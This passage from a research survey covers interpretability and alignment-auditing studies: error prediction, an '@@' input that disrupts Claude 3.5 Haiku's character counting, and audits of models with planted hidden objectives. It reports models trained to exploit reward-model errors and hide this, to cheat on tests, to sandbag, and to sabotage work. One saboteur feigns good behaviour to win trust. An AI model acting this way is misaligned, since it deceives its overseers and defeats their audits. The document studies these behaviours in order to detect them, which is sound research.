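| Recall facts, with different examples in the prompt | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Answer exam questions, with distracting text | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Follow an instruction, in a longer prompt | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.83 |

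The method tended to have the largest advantage on tasks with a well-understood algorithm, such as naming the recipient. It had little or no advantage on answering exam questions and following the instruction, tasks for which Huang and colleagues only partly understood how the model works.

Features that gave the researchers more reliable control over the answer generally predicted errors better, but some features in early layers predicted errors poorly even though they strongly affected the answer. Huang and colleagues think the model computes these features easily whether or not its final answer is right.

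Counterfactual simulation needs the changed prompt and an account of the steps the model takes to solve the task, but not the correct answer. For a task like comparing prices, anyone with such an account can calculate the correct answer and compare it with the model's. The method could be more useful for factual questions, where an evaluator may know roughly how the model retrieves an answer without knowing the answer.

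The method examines the model's activations on each new prompt, so it can flag likely errors on prompts an evaluator already has, but it cannot suggest which other prompts to try.

### A miscount in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Gurnee and colleagues used a mechanism to find an input that causes a failure. Many documents have a maximum line width, and language models learn to predict where the lines break. This is difficult because a model receives text as tokens of varying length, without the number of characters in each. It has to count the characters in the current line, compare the count with the width of earlier lines and determine whether the next word fits. In one prompt with a 50-character line limit, the next word, "aluminum", was too long for the line, and Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly predicted a line break with a probability of 0.79.

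The model represents the count as a position on a curve in a six-dimensional part of its activation space. Replacing this position with that of another count could change where the model broke the line. Some of the heads involved attend from each line break to the previous one.

They then examined these heads in other kinds of text. In code diffs, the heads sometimes attended to the marker `@@` instead of the previous line break, which suggested that `@@` might disrupt the count in ordinary prose. When the researchers inserted it into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the line's length, the heads attended to both the marker and the line break, and the model's prediction became unreliable. The marker also changed the model's answers to explicit requests to compare two lengths.

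Gurnee and colleagues tried 180 pairs of characters in the same positions to check whether any odd insertion would do this. Most pairs had a moderate effect, and a line break usually remained the most probable prediction. The few pairs that disrupted the prediction much more mostly looked like code or delimiters. Pairs that received more attention from the counting heads tended to disrupt the prediction more.

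A rule such as "count from the last line break, or from `@@`" could work well for both code and ordinary prose and fail only when the two are mixed. Gurnee and colleagues similarly suggest that the model misapplies something it learned from code. As with the small transformers that struggled with doubled letters, examining the mechanism led to an input that few evaluators would have thought of. The comparison of 180 pairs used only one prompt, so it does not show how often the model miscounts in practice.

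The researchers faced the problem of unknown candidates when they looked for the mechanism in a commercial language model. They first trained probes and edited activations, but made little progress because they didn't know which quantities to look for. For example, they had not thought to distinguish the current character count from the line width. They then used a crosscoder, a method related to sparse autoencoders, which found features for both without anyone specifying either. The features' roles became clear only when the researchers tested them on synthetic data with an exact rule, made by wrapping ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters.

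### A circuit score for image classifiers

In *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) tried to rank a group of models by how well they would generalize. Their Circuit Alignment Score compares the circuits that an image classifier uses in two domains, such as photographs and sketches. A classifier that generalizes well should use similar circuits for dogs in both domains, and different circuits for dogs and horses.

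Let Sᵢⱼ be the similarity, from 0 to 1, between the circuit for class i in one domain and the circuit for class j in the other. Then

score = (average of Sᵢⱼ where i = j) − (average of Sᵢⱼ where i ≠ j).

Suppose two classes have same-class similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 and cross-class similarities of 0.3 and 0.2. The score is then 0.85 − 0.25 = 0.6. It falls if a class's circuit changes between domains or if the circuits for different classes become more alike.

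Across 48 classifiers, the score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with accuracy on an unfamiliar domain. CKA, a common method that compares activations instead of circuits, reached 0.58. The classifiers combined four architectures, four training objectives and three kinds of regularization, so the correlation could partly reflect these differences. In the bracket experiment, the training settings alone predicted the rule very well until Li and colleagues tested unfamiliar combinations of those settings.

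Banerjee and colleagues also prove a guarantee about the ranking. If two classifiers' average scores differ by m, and this difference has a standard deviation of σ between domains, the probability of ranking them in the wrong order after sampling M domains is at most

σ² / (M × m²).

With m = 0.05 and σ = 0.1, this limit is 10% for 40 domains. For three domains it exceeds 100%, so it is uninformative. The guarantee also applies only to the ranking by score. To extend it to the ranking by accuracy, the researchers assume that the more accurate classifier always has the higher average score. They support this assumption with experiments but do not prove it.

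The result is at most indirect evidence about language models. An image classifier has a fixed set of classes, each with its own circuit, but a model that writes text has no obvious equivalent.

### The AIMO Interpretability Challenge

A competition in 2026 set a task much closer to that of a misgeneralization detector. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposes a companion contest to the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO), in which AI systems solve difficult mathematics problems. Participants in the companion contest receive a problem, a model that solves it and a type of change to the problem, and must predict whether the model will still succeed after the change.

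To create the labels, mathematicians turn each problem into a template with a short program that calculates the answer. For example, one template describes a triangle and asks for a length in a figure built on it. The organisers can choose new side lengths, within limits that keep the problem valid, and the program calculates the new answer. Olympiad problems then share one of the main advantages of formal languages, an unlimited supply of test cases with known answers. Other changes reword the problem, rename its variables, add irrelevant information or typos, or remove a condition so that the problem has no solution.

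A model counts as non-robust on a problem if it solves the original but fails on most of the changed versions. The organisers leave out unclear cases, such as models that solve the original only some of the time. They planned to use 180 problems and at least eight models, with 30 of the problems reserved for a private test set.

In early trials, GPT-5.2's accuracy on one problem fell from 100% to 60% after rewording, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy on another fell from 60% to 30% when the organisers added typos. Newer models have since replaced both, and the organisers chose these cases as examples of large drops. The round percentages suggest about ten attempts per version. If so, a drop from six correct answers to three would occur almost one time in five even if the typos had no effect.

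The organisers tested two simple detectors on an eight-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B:

| Detector | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% |
| Probe on the activations at the last token of the input | 58.4% (± 7.5) |
| Classifier based on the model's confidence while it reasons | 69.2% (± 10.1) |

Both did better than guessing on average, but the margins of error are wide, and the probe's average is only about one margin above 50%. These figures come from a small sample of public data, not the final test set.

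The rules allow participants to use weights, activations, token probabilities and other statistics. A submission has an hour per problem on a machine with eight GPUs, so it might reword the problem several times and check whether the model's answer changes. That could be a good way to measure robustness, but like running a bracket classifier on `)(`, it would only test the model's behavior and would not show that interpretability helps.

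A detector could also take a shortcut by recognizing the model. The Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* website describes a simpler version of the challenge, with one "robust" and one "spurious" model for each problem. The organisers promise that the public validation data will include every type of model in the private test. A detector could then learn which models tend to be robust and ignore how they solved the problem. In the version described by Štefánik and colleagues, the same model's label can vary between problems, which reduces this risk but does not remove it. The organisers plan to report results for each model separately, which should reveal this shortcut.

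The organisers scheduled the final leaderboard for 1 December 2026 and a workshop for 11 December. No final results appear to have been published by 5 December, so the early baselines are the only available evidence of how difficult the task is.

### Finding a planted objective

Participants in the AIMO challenge know what kind of failure to look for. Alignment audits are harder because investigators must find out whether a model has an undesirable objective without being told what it might be. To test the investigators, researchers plant an objective in a language model, much as others plant rules in small networks.

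Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025) trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, even when users would not want it. They first trained it on invented documents that described 52 errors in reward models. One supposed error was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, even when it doesn't belong there. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors and to conceal this.

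The model could have learned 47 separate habits from this training, or the general objective of doing whatever reward models rate highly. Both fit the training data. To tell them apart, the researchers tested the model on the five remaining errors and on new ones mentioned only in the prompt. The model exploited both kinds more often after the training, which favours the general objective. The five errors served the same purpose as separating strings in a bracket experiment.

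Marks and colleagues define objectives by behaviour, so a model has an objective if it consistently acts as though it were pursuing that objective in many settings, including unfamiliar ones. The model may have other objectives too, and it need not represent any of them internally. An objective in this sense is more than a rule for classifying strings, but tests on new inputs can still provide evidence that a model has one.

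Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the researchers had planted. Three had access to the model and its training data, and all of them found the objective. The fourth could only send messages to the model and failed. The successful teams found the few training documents that described the errors. Some used sparse autoencoder features active on those documents, and others got the model to reveal information with carefully designed prompts.

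The fastest team used a sparse autoencoder, but Marks and colleagues later found that an ordinary search for texts with similar meanings could have led to the same documents. The model's behaviour depended on facts stated explicitly in a small part of its training data, so the game may have been unrealistically easy for anyone who could read that data. The game also can't show which method works best, because there were only four teams and they differed in size and background. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) provides a public version of the model and its data so that others can run such comparisons.

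### Success rates on 56 models

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, including constant flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and a habit of giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. They trained four models for each behaviour, combining two ways of planting it with two ways of discouraging confessions.

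An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and submitted ten guesses. A run counted as successful if any guess matched the planted behaviour. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most settings it also had one extra tool. It ran 16 times on each combination of model and tool.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Another AI model writes texts for the target to continue without chat formatting | 58.0% |
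| Another AI model sets up prompts that make the target write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Another AI model writes openings that the target must use in its answers | 51.6% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools change only how the target receives its input or starts its output. They helped only when another model generated many varied prompts. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, they did no better than ordinary chat.

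Tools that read or change activations had mixed results. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that learned their behaviour from documents describing it and received the weaker training against confessions. On models with the stronger training, which directly penalized confessions, they lowered it by about 3.5 percentage points. The hardest models learned their behaviour from example conversations and then received the stronger training. The average success rate on these was 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

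Some of the models were selectively sceptical of laws that regulate AI, and internal evidence helped the agent discover this. With ordinary chat, the agent found the behaviour in one of 16 runs on one such model. With a sparse autoencoder, it succeeded in eight, because it saw features related to AI governance and asked about the subject. But two of the external tools succeeded in 15 runs, and a tool that describes activations in words succeeded in 14.

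In other cases the agent had useful evidence and drew the wrong conclusion. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected answers only for the test cases. A sparse autoencoder revealed features about the formats used in programming contests, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code. Honesty steering was misleading because the steered models often reported faults they did not have.

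The success rates are most useful for comparing tools. With ten guesses, an agent might name a common fault such as flattery without much evidence. Every model in the benchmark also has a planted behaviour, so the rates do not measure how often an auditor would report a fault in a harmless model. Sheshadri and colleagues add that behaviours planted by this kind of narrow training may leave clearer traces than faults that develop gradually during ordinary training.

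Observing a model from the outside is not always enough to detect hidden capabilities. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five models, some of which hid their capabilities under certain conditions. Sheshadri and colleagues report that auditors who could only observe the models from the outside failed to identify the ones that did this.

### Saboteurs and harmless controls

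In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) included harmless models in their test. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting files or damaging code, and mixed them with two versions that had received other training. Petri generated about 2,100 test conversations with each model. A human auditor then had two hours to review the results and decide which models were saboteurs.

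The auditor classified all five models correctly, assigning a probability above 97% to each saboteur and below 50% to each harmless model. Petri alone identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had produced clear evidence against the other two, and its scores for individual conversations usually reflected this. But the evidence disappeared when it summarized thousands of conversations, partly because the harmless models also misbehaved in various ways. An average score can therefore hide rare sabotage, just as high average accuracy can hide a transformer's failure on strings of doubled letters.

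These saboteurs were relatively easy to catch because the researchers had not trained them to hide. One still considered whether it was being tested. When asked to deploy another AI model without authorization, it refused, reasoning that this might win trust it could use for sabotage later. An auditor who saw only the refusal would have judged the model well behaved. Its written reasoning revealed the problem, but a model trained to conceal its aims might not write that reasoning down. Treutlein and colleagues name models that recognize tests as an important case for future work.

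### Which toy findings hold at scale

Some of the findings from toy networks have close counterparts in larger models, while others have been tested only indirectly.

| Finding in toy networks | Evidence from larger models | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Models with the same score can follow different rules | 100 copies of BERT | Reproduced in an early language model |
| A mechanism can point to an unexpected failure | `@@` in Claude 3.5 Haiku | Reproduced in one detailed case |
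| The method of planting can affect a detector's score | Audits of 56 models | Reproduced |
| One head can reveal the learned rule | Character counting in Claude 3.5 Haiku uses many heads | Contradicted in one case |
| Features a model does not use can predict its behaviour | Probes lost accuracy on changed prompts | Challenged, but by a different kind of test |
| The local learning coefficient might reveal a wrong rule | No blind test | Untested |

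The warning about simplified explanations also has some support. Besides the small code-completion models, Lee and colleagues cite a sparse autoencoder feature that seemed to represent a language model's refusals. Researchers had identified it in chat conversations, but it failed to generalize to ordinary web text. One feature does not show how common such failures are.

The evidence on unused features is harder to judge because it comes from different prompts for one model. A fair test at scale would need many language models that score alike on familiar data but generalize differently. The BERT experiment produced such a group by fine-tuning one pretrained model repeatedly, which takes far less compute than training each model from scratch. Researchers could then fit a predictor on the activations of some copies and test it on the rest.

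None of these studies tests a detector on a large language model whose wrong rule arose naturally and is known exactly. The audits use models that were deliberately trained in the unwanted behaviour. The AIMO challenge uses failures that nobody planted, but its labels record only whether a model still succeeds after a change to the problem, not which rule it followed when it failed.
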